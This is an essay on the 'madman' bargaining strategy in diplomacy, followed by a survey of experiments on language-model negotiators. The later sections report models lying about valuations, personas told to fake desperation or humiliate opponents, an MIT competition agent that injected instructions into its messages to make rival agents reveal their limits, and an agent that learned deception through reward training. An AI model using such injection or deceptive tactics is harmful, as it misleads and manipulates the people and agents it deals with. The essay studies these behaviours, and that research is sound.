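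Sagan and Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003) accepts the Vietnam explanation and calls the result "the worst of all worlds", because the alert was both ineffective and dangerous. One danger came from High Heels, an annual exercise the Pentagon had already scheduled, in which commanders around the world practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Intelligence officials warned that the Soviets might intercept a practice message about nuclear use while watching real bombers stand by. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so the Pentagon limited the exercise to officials in the Washington area.

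Nixon also had less control over the details than the plan required. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes commanders who resisted his orders, ignored them or obeyed only in part, and others who carried them out with extra vigour when it suited their own organisations, so the alert was only "loosely coupled" to what the president wanted. American bomber movements partly reflected the habits of the Strategic Air Command, which made them a less reliable guide to Nixon's state of mind for anyone watching in Moscow.

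The 1969 alert is a clear example of a signal-action gap, since Nixon had threatened an attack and then cancelled it. It is a weaker test of the madman strategy, because nobody has shown that Soviet leaders considered whether Nixon was mad. If they concluded anything, it may have been that he was bluffing. A Soviet official said in October 1973 that Nixon "used to exaggerate his intentions regularly" with alerts and leaks.

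### Aides who cannot restrain the president

In Haldeman's account, it is Nixon's aides, not Nixon himself, who claim that he is mad and that they cannot stop him. Kissinger staged a small version of this in late September 1969, when he took a phone call during a meeting with Dobrynin that he and Nixon had arranged in advance. He then told the ambassador that, in the president's words, the train had left the station and was heading down the tracks.

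A leader who wants to look mad has good reasons to use a messenger. An aide who seems afraid of his employer is more convincing than a leader who announces that he is crazy, which sounds planned. The aide can also answer the obvious objection that generals and ministers would stop a mad president before he did anything terrible. And because the aide appears sane and seems to want a deal, the target may believe that a concession will calm things down.

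Dobrynin had good reason to suspect that Kissinger, as Nixon's aide, was saying what Nixon wanted him to say. The claim that nobody could restrain Nixon was also untrue. Laird argued against the bombing, the demonstrators frightened the White House, and Nixon backed down.

Donald Trump gave a similar instruction in 2017, when his government was renegotiating a trade agreement with South Korea. Jonathan Swan of Axios reported that Trump told his negotiators to warn the Koreans that "this crazy guy will pull out of the deal" unless they made concessions. As in 1969, the negotiators were to appear reasonable and present their boss as uncontrollable. The two countries agreed on a revised deal in March 2018. It doubled the number of cars that each American manufacturer could sell in South Korea under American safety standards, and let the United States keep its tariff on Korean trucks for another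 20 years.

The "crazy guy" act is hard to credit for the deal with South Korea. Leaving a trade agreement is far less drastic than starting a nuclear war, and Trump had already pulled out of a larger agreement, the Trans-Pacific Partnership, so his threat to leave was credible even if he was sane. South Korea also had a separate reason to settle, because it wanted an exemption from new American steel tariffs. And Swan's story appeared in October 2017, months before the deal, so Korean officials could read that the craziness was scripted.

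How well such a warning works depends on whether the target thinks the messenger has seen the leader up close and would tell the truth about him. An AI adviser might therefore be a better or a worse messenger than Kissinger.

### Which reputations help

Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, conclude that madman tactics "typically fail to strengthen deterrence or generate bargaining leverage" for three reasons. The target may not receive the leader's intended message, as in 1969. It may receive the message but not believe it, or it may believe that the leader is mad and still refuse to yield, because a madman cannot promise to behave well afterwards.

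Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union from the mid-1950s to 1964, cultivated an image of volatility with some success. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, said Khrushchev "could be expected to commit irrational acts". In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to withdraw their troops from West Berlin. They stayed, and he let the deadline pass. He renewed the demand in 1961 and they stayed again, though East Germany built the Berlin Wall that August. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in a 2017 book on nuclear coercion, found that Khrushchev, Nixon and North Korea's leaders all failed to persuade opponents that they were mad enough to carry out their nuclear threats. Western officials apparently believed that Khrushchev was emotional, but not that he would start a nuclear war over Berlin.

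His temper may also have become too familiar. Seanon Wong, who studied the same crisis, argues that anger can influence a negotiation when it comes from a leader who is usually stoic. If so, the other side learns little from an outburst by a leader who is often angry.

McManus looks more closely at the third reason, the lack of assurance. Her two distinctions give four types of perceived madness, and she illustrates each with a leader whose opponents saw him that way. The table gives her predictions about success in getting concessions.

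| How opponents see the leader | Only on certain issues, or when provoked | In everything |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs consequences, but has extreme goals | Helpful (Hitler, early in the 1938 Sudetenland crisis) | Harmful (Saddam Hussein) |
| Does not always weigh consequences | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) | Harmful (Muammar al-Qaddafi) |

A leader who wants everything gives his opponents a reason to fight now, before their concessions make him stronger. One with violent mood swings offers them as little assurance as any other erratic threatener. A leader who lashes out only when provoked is easier to live with, but his threats are less effective than a single-minded fanatic's. Opponents cannot be sure that he will fight, and some who would give way if war were certain will resist if it is only possible.

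Hitler's case fits this scheme well. In September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany should have the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Their leaders thought at first that his extreme goal was to unite Germans in one country, which suggested that he would then stop. In March 1939 he occupied Prague, which the goal of uniting Germans could not explain, and within weeks Britain had promised to defend Poland. His threats were still as believable as in 1938, but there was no longer any assurance that he would stop if he got what he demanded.

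McManus offers these cases as a first check on whether her theory is plausible, and warns that other factors affected the outcomes. She also had few leaders to choose from. Hitler's success is evidence that seeming mad can help, but hardly that feigning madness can, since he went on to fight the war he had threatened.

A larger test points the same way. *Crazy Like a Fox* (McManus, 2021) used news reports to measure how mad leaders seemed to others, and compared this with how their countries fared. It found that a reputation for madness made other states more likely to challenge a country, and rarely helped once a crisis had begun. A summary of an earlier version for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2017) reported one result that did favour the madman strategy, on whether the target of a military move answers with one of its own.

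### Putin and Trump

Vladimir Putin's war in Ukraine is harder to classify. Days before the invasion of February 2022, the columnist Gideon Rachman wrote in the *Financial Times* that Putin's long nationalist essays, his isolation during the pandemic and his planned nuclear exercises could be a madman strategy. Rachman thought him shrewd and calculating, but added that the line between acting like a madman and being one is "disconcertingly thin". Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert in the first days of the war.

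Putin's threats failed to make Ukraine, their main target, surrender. Western governments sent weapons but kept their own troops out of the fighting. They would have avoided a direct war with Russia even if Putin had seemed sane, because Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads. A defender of the strategy could still count their restraint as a success, but no one can say how much extra caution his apparent state of mind produced.

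Trump has been open about his interest in the tactic. Before his first election he complained that American foreign policy was too predictable, and said he did not want foreign adversaries "to know what I'm thinking". Some of this is ordinary military secrecy rather than the madman strategy. Hiding the date of an attack, for example, works even for a leader whom everyone considers sane.

During the 2024 campaign, Trump suggested that his reputation would help deter China from attacking Taiwan and push Russia towards peace in Ukraine. In January 2025, as his second term began, McManus argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Trump was weakening the tactic by talking about it, because a leader who explains that his madness is a strategy gives people reason to doubt it. Trump's officials have done this too. In April 2025 he announced steep tariffs on imports from most of the world, and a week later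 he suspended many of the highest rates for 90 days. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the tariffs as a negotiating strategy, whereas Nixon's aides were supposed to tell foreigners that the president was beyond their control. According to Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, the trade war might have a strategic logic but will probably fail.

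Jonathan Stevenson, a security analyst, had raised the problem of assurance in the *New York Times* in 2017, when Trump was threatening North Korea. He argued that Nixon tried to seem like a man who had been pushed too far and would return to his senses if the other side gave in. Trump's threats were his standard way of operating, so North Korea had little reason to expect them to end. The madness Nixon tried to project belongs in the left-hand column of McManus's table, and Trump's behavior belongs in the right.

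The same question came up over Iran. *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory*, a Washington Examiner commentary from August 2026, describes a pattern in which Trump claimed that peace was near and then took further military action. It suggests he may be feigning irrationality, and contrasts him with Nixon, who used the tactic selectively and in secret. The attacks support the threat if Iran thinks its refusals set them off, but they remove its reason to yield if it expects them whatever it does.

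### The best cases for the strategy

Supporters can point to several results. Trump threatened North Korea with destruction in 2017 and met its leader, Kim Jong Un, in Singapore in 2018. He later said people had called his approach crazy and that it had brought Kim to the table when nobody else could. In 2018 Turkey released Andrew Brunson, an American pastor, after Trump threatened its economy. In 2025, after years of hints that the United States might not defend allies who spent too little, NATO's members agreed to aim for 5 per cent of national income on defence and related spending by 2035.

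Each of these has another explanation. North Korea had long wanted a meeting with an American president, and it kept its nuclear weapons. Sanctions on Turkey did the United States little harm, so Trump did not have to look irrational to make the threat believable. European governments were also rearming because Russia had invaded Ukraine. The NATO case is perhaps the strongest of the three, because abandoning the alliance would have hurt the United States too, and allies took the possibility seriously. But they may have thought that Trump did not value the alliance, rather than that he was mad. In McManus's terms, that would make him a leader with an unusual goal on one issue, the type she expects to succeed.

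Psychologists have better-controlled evidence, though from negotiations with much smaller stakes. Marwan Sinaceur and colleagues reported in 2013 that negotiators whose emotions swung unpredictably won larger concessions than those who were steadily angry. In earlier experiments, Sinaceur and Larissa Tiedens found that anger worked on people with poor alternatives to a deal. This suggests that an outburst is less useful against someone with a good alternative, who can leave. A country under threat of attack cannot leave, but it may be able to fight, find allies or build its own weapons.

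### Why the record is hard to read

A count of wins and losses could make the strategy look worse than it is, because leaders may turn to it when they are already losing. Nixon ordered the alert only after his feints had failed and he had given up the attack. A tactic used from a weak position will often fail even if it improves the odds. Another problem, described in the LSE summary, is that real madness leads to mistakes. If some of the leaders with a reputation for madness really were irrational, their poor results may reflect bad decisions rather than how well feigning madness works for a sane leader.

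Scholars may also miss successes, because if feigned madness deters an attack, there is no crisis to count. A leader who feigned madness perfectly would be remembered as truly mad unless an insider had recorded the pretence, as Haldeman did in his diary. Historians can study Nixon's pretence because his aides wrote it down and the government eventually declassified the papers.

The record can also make feigned madness look more effective than it was. Leaders and their admirers claim credit for whatever happens after a threat, as Eisenhower did over Korea. Small states give way to the United States or Russia for many reasons, so observers can mistake the effect of a country's power for the effect of its leader's apparent madness.

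Survey experiments avoid some of these difficulties. The researcher invents a crisis, describes the leader as mad to a randomly chosen part of the sample, and compares the answers. Because the choice is random, the comparison does not depend on who had the weaker army or made more mistakes. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius*, ran five such experiments and found clearer support for the strategy than most earlier research had. Seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but it also significantly damaged the leader's standing with their own public, which could offset some of the gain. Survey respondents are not under threat, so the foreign advantage might be larger or smaller in a real crisis.

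A president who looks mad in public can be sure that his enemies will notice, but so will the voters and legislators who can stop him. This helps explain the odd form of Nixon's alert. The Pentagon hid it from the American public and from allies while trying to make it visible to Soviet intelligence, which let Nixon look dangerous in Moscow without alarming voters at home. But secrecy ruled out speeches, open troop movements and anything else that might have told the Soviets what the alert was for.

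## Language models in bargaining, left alone and told to act desperate or hostile

Researchers who study language models can run the same negotiation with and without an instruction to put on an act, which historians cannot do with Nixon's pretence of madness. In simulated sales and money-splitting games, they have given some agents no persona prompt and told others to beg, use insults or act angry. None of these acts is quite the same as feigning madness, so the experiments test the madman strategy only indirectly.

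### Haggling without a persona

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models haggle over a house and compared them with people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment. The asking price was $240,000. The seller would take no less than $225,000, the buyer could pay no more than $235,000, and neither knew the other's limit. Each model played 100 negotiations against itself.

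People usually settled at $230,000, halfway between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum. Model buyers offered around $225,000, the seller's minimum, and the models' median sale prices ran from $225,000 to $228,500. Model sellers often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions. The buyers may have offered so little because they were told to. In the prompts that Shah and colleagues print for a later set of scenarios, the buyer's target price is $225,000.

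To measure rigidity, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers,

*y*(*x*) = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*),

where *x* is the turn and *y* the offer. The offers centre on *d*, *b* is half the total distance the negotiator moves, *a* is how abruptly it moves and *c* sets when. More than half of the movement falls within a window about 1.32/|*a*| turns wide. For a negotiation of *T* turns, their Concession-Rigidity Index is

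CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*|*T*).

A score near 1 means the negotiator made its concessions in one short burst, and a score near 0 means it spread them over the whole conversation. Human sellers scored 0.72 in talks averaging 5.6 turns, so their burst lasted about a turn and a half.

| | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.008 | 0.58 | $225,000 |
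| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 |

By this index, people are more rigid than nearly all the models. But the formula leaves out *b*, the size of the concession, so a seller who cuts the price by $10,000 in one step scores the same as one who cuts it by $500. GPT-4o-mini's sellers have the highest score in the table but typically sold at the lowest price a seller could accept. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers have the lowest score, yet their offers centred on the price they usually paid, so they can hardly have conceded anything. Shah and colleagues also describe the index as the share of turns in which a negotiator refuses to concede, which is a different quantity.

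The models' offers seem stuck, in that they barely respond to bargaining power. Shah and colleagues wrote six further scenarios in which time pressure and outside options made one or both sides strong or weak. When the prompts included details of the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six. Even in the scenario with a strong buyer, o4-mini's buyers typically paid $235,000, the most they could afford.

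Inflexibility explains this better than strategy does. The behavior is not a commitment tactic, because the models gave their counterparts no evidence that they could not back down, and some held to prices that suited the other side.

The models sometimes invented an outside option, such as another interested buyer. Shah and colleagues report that o4-mini did so 7 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5 per cent, against 3 per cent for people. This is an ordinary bluff, because a buyer who really had a similar house available at $226,000 would be rational to refuse $230,000. A buyer feigning irrationality claims they would refuse even without a better option.

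Other models from the same period conceded easily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of three trade coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. They ran the game with 216 people, then with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The models sometimes offered five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have left the proposer worse off. The other players rarely rejected them.

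### What newer models do with a final offer

Newer models bargain harder. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They gave the models no persona and told them to maximise their own gains. In one game, two copies of a model took turns naming a price, and the last message could only accept or reject. When both sides knew the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation, GPT-5.1 reached its last possible offer in 17 of 30 six-message negotiations, and in 13 of those it demanded more than it had before. When both sides knew only whether a profitable deal existed, it reached that point 5 times and raised its demand twice.

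A player who rejects a final offer gets nothing, so a rational proposer can ask for nearly everything, even though raising a demand at the last moment looks reckless. GPT-5.1 both made and accepted such offers. In games with one offer and one reply, its sellers took 97.3 per cent of the gains when they made the offer and 0.4 per cent when they could only respond, a share that a stubborn player would have rejected. With six messages the split was less extreme, at 74.5 and 32.6 per cent.

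Some of the new models also overreached in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price at the same time. When everyone knew everyone else's costs and valuations, sellers asked for more above their costs, and most models' buyers offered less. Claude Opus 5.5 then achieved 64.1 per cent of the possible gains, down from 94.6 per cent when the players knew only how the others ranked. No trader saw another's price before submitting their own, so the overreaching was greed or miscalculation rather than a bluff.

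A few models have refused offers that would have left them better off. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, tested GPT-4 in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. GPT-4 accepted almost every offer above zero and sometimes named the ultimatum game in its written reasoning. When the researchers added an extra turn at the start, which did not change the final choice, GPT-4 became less likely to accept an offer the less fair it was. It may have remembered the rational answer to the classic game from its training text.

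GPT-5.4 refused offers in a game against people, even though delay made points worth less. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 52 participants bargained with it over 100 points, while another 26 bargained with each other. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse and make a counteroffer, and the first could refuse that and make a final offer. For the second player, points won in the second stage were worth only 40 per cent as much as points won in the first.

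As second player, GPT-5.4 refused 41 of 260 opening offers. In 40 of those cases, it would have earned more by accepting the offer than by having its counteroffer accepted. It asked for about 42 points on average in its counteroffers, which would be worth only about 17 after the delay. Refusing an offer of 30 to ask for 42 would therefore have lost it about 13 points, even if the other player had agreed.

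This doesn't look like an act meant to frighten anyone, because GPT-5.4 offered the other player more than half in its counteroffers and kept no memory between rounds. People did the same thing. In the version where GPT-5.4's points went to nobody, all 18 of the participants' refusals of its offers were to their own disadvantage in this way. The model may be imitating how people write about unfair offers, though the experiment can't show where the behaviour came from.

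### Begging and insulting on instruction

The best-known test of persona prompts comes from Bianchi and colleagues, who built a set of bargaining games called NegotiationArena. They compared several models without personas but tested the personas only on a November 2023 version of GPT-4. One player was always a copy with the ordinary prompt. The other was either a second ordinary copy or a copy with one of two personas, and each pairing played each game 80 times.

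The "Desperate" prompt for the ultimatum game read "You must fake being desperate. Supplicate and beg to get more dollars." The prompt for the hostile persona, "Cunning", began "You are cunning and sly in your plan to get more than your opponent" and then added "Humiliate your opponent as much as possible. Insult them." The prompts for the other games differed only in what the agent was trying to gain.

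There were three games.

- In the ultimatum game, the first player had $100 to divide, and the players could make counteroffers for up to eight rounds. If they did not agree, both got nothing.
- In the resource exchange, one player held 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other held the reverse, and each tried to increase its total.
- In the sale, an object cost the seller 40 units of an invented currency and was worth 60 to the buyer. The second player was the buyer.

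Both personas raised the second player's average payoff and its chance of coming out ahead, and an agent that pretended to be desperate could earn 20 per cent more against ordinary GPT-4. The difference was clearest in the ultimatum game, where an ordinary second player almost never got more than half. The Cunning player won 82 per cent of the games that had a winner. In one, it called its opponent's negotiation skills "as underwhelming as your initial offer", demanded at least $70 and got $65.

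The Cunning player's average payoff in that game was still only about $49, much the same as the ordinary player's, because it failed to reach a deal in some games. Bianchi and colleagues do not give a figure for how often this happened. If the Cunning player's successful deals averaged $65, a $49 average over all games would mean that about one game in four ended with nothing.

### Why desperation is not madness

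Acting desperate and acting mad should have opposite effects on a selfish opponent's offer. Suppose two players are dividing $100 and the second begs for money to pay the rent. He is admitting that he needs the deal, which makes a refusal less credible, so a selfish opponent should offer him less. If he instead announces that he would rather both got nothing than take under $80, and the opponent believes him, his refusal becomes more credible and the opponent should give him $80.

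When begging works, it must therefore work in some other way. With people, the obvious explanation is pity. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *EmoDistill* that developers train models to be helpful, polite and accommodating, which can become a weakness when the other side uses emotional language. A model that gives in to begging may still resist a threat.

The two acts can be combined. Schelling's man on the porch is more believable if he seems desperate for his $10. A desperate seller who says he will lose everything at a low price is also making a claim about his costs, and a sane person with those costs would refuse it.

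Hostility is closer to madness, because a furious person might refuse a good offer out of spite. But the Cunning prompt tells the agent to follow a sly plan to get more, and an opponent who notices the plan should expect the agent to take the money in the end.

It is also unclear how much of the personas' success came from the emotion, because a persona prompt can change an agent's demands as well as its tone. In Bianchi and colleagues' sale game, ordinary GPT-4 players tended to split the difference between the last two offers, and the final price closely followed the opening price, with a rank correlation of 0.72. An agent would have done well against them just by asking for more. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to keep the offers the same and change only the words around them.

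Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, used the same sale game with six models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They gave both sides personas and ran 1,737 games. The table shows average prices for four of the seven personas. Higher prices favor the seller.

| Persona | When selling | When buying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.54 | 50.99 |
| Desperate | 47.50 | 46.74 |
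| Cunning | 55.08 | 47.04 |
| Competitive | 55.96 | 46.38 |

Acting desperate helped buyers but did not raise sellers' average price. One reason may be an error in the prompt. In a game that Jeon and colleagues reproduce, the desperate seller is told to plead "to lower the ZUP you have to spend", which makes sense only for a buyer (ZUP is the invented currency). The Competitive persona did about as well as the Cunning one, though it was not told to deceive, which again suggests that much of the gain came from hard demands. The figures do not show how often each persona lost the sale, because a "draw" could be a failed deal or a sale at exactly 50.

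The printed game also contains something close to the madman strategy. In private reasoning that the seller could not see, the buyer wrote at the start that the seller's emotional appeal "seems like a negotiation tactic". By the end, the seller was pleading on its knees for 50. The buyer considered pushing for less but wrote that the seller "might walk away out of desperation or dignity", and paid 50. The seller's cost was 40, so refusing any higher price would have been irrational. The buyer suspected an act but still allowed for the chance that the desperation was real. This is a single game, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice.

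### Anger that refuses its own winnings

Anger should be a better test, since an angry negotiator might prefer no deal to a bad one. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) gave buyers and sellers one of five emotions or none, and had every combination haggle over 350 real products. They used five models that were old by 2026 standards, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They ran each combination three times per product at each of two budgets, for a total of 75,600 negotiations per model.

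| Buyer's emotion | Deals reached | Ended in rejection | Seller's average price cut per turn, as share of retail price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.39% | 87% | 12.7% |
| None | 15.33% | 57% | 6.3% |
| Happiness | 28.91% | 30% | 4.5% |

The deal rates are low partly because, in half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, to test whether the agents would recognise an impossible deal. In the other half, the rates must have been roughly twice the overall rates, but angry buyers would still have closed fewer than one deal in a hundred.

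Sellers cut their prices twice as fast for angry buyers as for buyers with no emotion, but the angry buyers then turned the lower prices down. Buyers decided whether to accept, so the angry ones ended their own deals. Someone who was only pretending to be angry would have taken the discount. The prompt seems to have changed what the agents were willing to accept as well as how they talked, so they behaved more like an irrational negotiator than like Nixon, who feigned irrationality.

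The wording may partly explain why angry buyers did badly. The instruction that went with anger was to "resist aggressive discount requests", which suits a seller better than a buyer. But Luca and colleagues also ran a version that gave only the name of the emotion, and angry buyers did just as badly.

Angry sellers did not control the final decision, and their results are less extreme. They closed 5.9 per cent of deals, against 12.3 per cent for sellers with no emotion. When they sold, they made 17.8 per cent over cost instead of 12.8 per cent. Multiplying the closing rate by the profit gives a rough return per attempt of 1.1 per cent for angry sellers and 1.6 per cent for sellers with no emotion, so the higher price did not make up for the lost sales.

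A well-timed outburst might still help. Long and colleagues tested 28 single-emotion prompts in a debt negotiation, running the same 20 scenarios 20 times with each prompt. Several emotions raised or lowered the agent's score, but another model assigned that score by grading each message, so it doesn't measure money won. They argue that telling an agent to be angry isn't specific enough, because it could reply with a believable refusal or an empty ultimatum. They then trained an agent to choose its emotion at each turn.

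### When people choose the manner

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote a few prompts each. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote the instructions. Entrants could test and revise their agents before the final round, in which every agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each of three exercises: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Including the preliminary round, the competition produced 180,098 negotiations.

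Another model, GPT-4.5, then rated each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs, and on dominance, meaning firmness and forcefulness about one's own needs. An agent could be both warm and dominant, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that either quality changed the effect of the other.

| | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
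| Reaching a deal | More often | Less often |
| Value claimed in price haggling, counting failures | More | More |
| Points in multi-issue talks, counting failures | More | No clear effect |
| Points in multi-issue talks that ended in a deal | Fewer | More |

In multi-issue negotiations, warm agents got slightly worse terms but came out ahead overall because they reached more deals. In a hypothetical example, an agent that wins 60 per cent of the value in 70 per cent of its talks averages 42 per cent, while one that wins 50 per cent of the value in 90 per cent of its talks averages 45 per cent. Dominant agents showed the opposite pattern, but they still came out ahead overall in simple haggling over a price.

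These results count against the view that threats of mutual loss win over many short encounters, because agents lose so much when deals fail, but they do not test it directly. A dominant agent can be sane, and the competition involved single meetings with no record of past behaviour, so no agent could build a reputation across negotiations. Entrants also had a reason to make their agents pleasant, since the prizes depended partly on how satisfied the other agent was. The warm prompts may also have been better in other ways.

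In a smaller trial in December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let about seventy people use Claude agents to buy and sell real goods for a week. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an interview beforehand recorded each person's prices and preferred negotiating style, which went into the agent's instructions. Erdogan and colleagues report that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000.

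According to the blogger dgallitelli, about 41 per cent of the participants asked for aggressive bargaining. The agents adopted the tone they were given, and one played an exasperated cowboy throughout. Aggressive sellers seemed to earn $6.04 more per item, but they had also set asking prices $26 higher, and the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for that. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* likewise reports that harsher instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price.

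The evidence for feigned desperation therefore comes from models of 2023 and 2024, and it is mixed. Project Deal comes closest to testing later models, but it concerned aggression, and its participants chose their own styles rather than being assigned them at random. With only 186 deals, it could also have missed a small effect. Nobody seems to have repeated the Desperate and Cunning comparison on models as capable as those Erdogan and colleagues tested, so it is unclear whether such models would still give way to begging.

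### Who is fooled

A model can be deceived by a false statement or by a performance, and there is more evidence about false statements. Models make many of these without being instructed to. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) counted a bargaining agent as lying if it overstated its valuation by more than 10 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 and Llama 3.3 usually lied by a small amount, for instance giving 11 when the true value was 10. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly gave numbers many times too large, up to the limit of a trillion when the instructions were permissive.

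A valuation of a trillion is a poor example of feigned irrationality, because the agent is claiming to want the item very much, not to be indifferent to its own losses. A careful counterpart also has no reason to believe such an absurd number.

Lying on a more modest scale seems to go with better results. In 3,270 negotiations, *PieArena* (2026) found that a side which told one more lie per message than its opponent took about 3 percentage points more of the value. The typical gap in lying was smaller, so the typical advantage was nearer 2 points. The analysis covered only talks that ended in a deal, so it leaves out any that lies ruined, and the sides that lied more may also have been better negotiators in other respects.

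Models can sometimes resist false claims. *Used Car Salesbots?* found that agents that lacked information were only mildly credulous, and that better-informed agents lied without gaining the advantage that standard theory predicts. In one game that Erdogan and colleagues describe, GPT-5.1 played against a copy of itself and asked for 93.3 per cent of the gains, up from 26.7 per cent, calling the new split "more balanced". The other copy objected, and they reached a fairer deal. In another game, Gemini rejected GPT-5.1's claim that no useful trade existed and found the best one available.

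An agent can win a great deal without feigning irrationality if its counterpart has certain weaknesses. "Inject+Voss", one of the most successful agents at claiming value in the MIT competition, inserted instructions in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. If a newly revealed limit was better than the current offer, it asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" In Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a deal that would have left it worse off than no deal in 8.9 per cent of cases where it had no information about the other side's valuation.

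Fu and colleagues found that people offered GPT-5.4 somewhat less than they offered each other, an average of 38.2 points out of 100 compared with 41.7. GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of exactly 40 in 128 of 130 games. People accepted 86 per cent of GPT-5.4's offers of less than half the points, and 85 per cent of such offers from a human.

Acceptance of GPT-5.4's low offers rose to 98 per cent in a version of the experiment where its earnings might be paid to another participant. Fu and colleagues think people were reluctant to hurt a human beneficiary. But the researchers had told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so some may have accepted because they thought they could get the points back. If Fu and colleagues are right, an agent might gain more by mentioning the person it works for than by acting angry.

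The players in that game exchanged only numbers, so GPT-5.4 could not express anger or be bluffed in words. In Qian and colleagues' study, people and models never interacted. To test whether people and models can intimidate each other, an experimenter would have to let them talk, randomly assign the angry or desperate manner, and record each side's estimate of how likely the other was to actually walk away.

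## What bargaining agents learn when they are rewarded for the outcome

Reward training makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever it said and did before a good score. This could teach it when insulting its counterpart improves its score, which an agent that insults because a prompt told it to has not learned. Bluffing can become more common in the same way without anyone asking for it, as long as the agent already bluffs sometimes.

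### Feigned interest in worthless books

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained an early agent of this kind at Facebook. Two players had to divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items that added up to 10 points. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then had it negotiate with a frozen copy of itself and adjusted it after each conversation. Every word the agent had produced received a credit of

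γ<sup>*T*−*t*</sup> (*r* − μ),

where *r* is the agent's score, μ is its average score so far, *T* is the length of the conversation, *t* is the word's position in it and γ is 0.95. Suppose the agent scores 8 when its average is 6. Its last word gets a credit of 2, a word ten places earlier gets about 1.2, and the agent becomes more likely to use all of them in similar situations. After a score of 4, the credits are negative. The formula cannot tell which words won the deal, so a lie that made no difference gets the same credit as a good argument in the same place. Only over many conversations do the words that tend to go with high scores pull ahead.

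Some versions of the agent also planned each message by drafting ten replies, simulating five continuations of each, and sending the reply with the best expected score.

In one negotiation with a person, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. The agent first offered the person the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it replied, "I need the hats and you can have the rest". The person accepted, and the agent got all 10 points by giving up books that were worth nothing to it.

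Lewis and colleagues found many cases like this and concluded that their agents had learned to deceive. But the agent in this example also planned ahead, so it may have found the trick that way rather than through training. The trick is also not feigned irrationality, because a sane person who really liked books might have made the same first offer.

The agents' stubbornness is more relevant to feigned irrationality. Those that pursued points often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. The table shows average scores out of 10, counting failed negotiations as zero.

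| Agent | Score against frozen copy | Deals with frozen copy | Score against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 88% | 4.7 | 77% |
| Reward training | 7.1 | 90% | 4.3 | 67% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 93% | 5.2 | 72% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94% | 4.6 | 57% |

Reward training alone made the agent much better against its training partner, a frozen copy of itself, and slightly worse against people. The frozen copy usually gave in to a repeated demand. People often walked away with nothing instead, so the human players, rather than the agent, gave up points to avoid a bad deal. The agent had learned a weakness of its partner that it could exploit without making anyone think it was irrational.

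### False limits

More recent studies train language models with the same basic method. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-30B, to buy products listed on Amazon. An untrained copy of the model played the seller. If the buyer's budget is *B*, the seller's cost is *C* and they agree on a price *P*, the buyer's reward is

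*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|.

The buyer earned a reward of 1 for paying only the seller's cost, 0 for paying its whole budget or failing to agree, and −1 for offering more than its budget. It attempted each purchase eight times, and the algorithm reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

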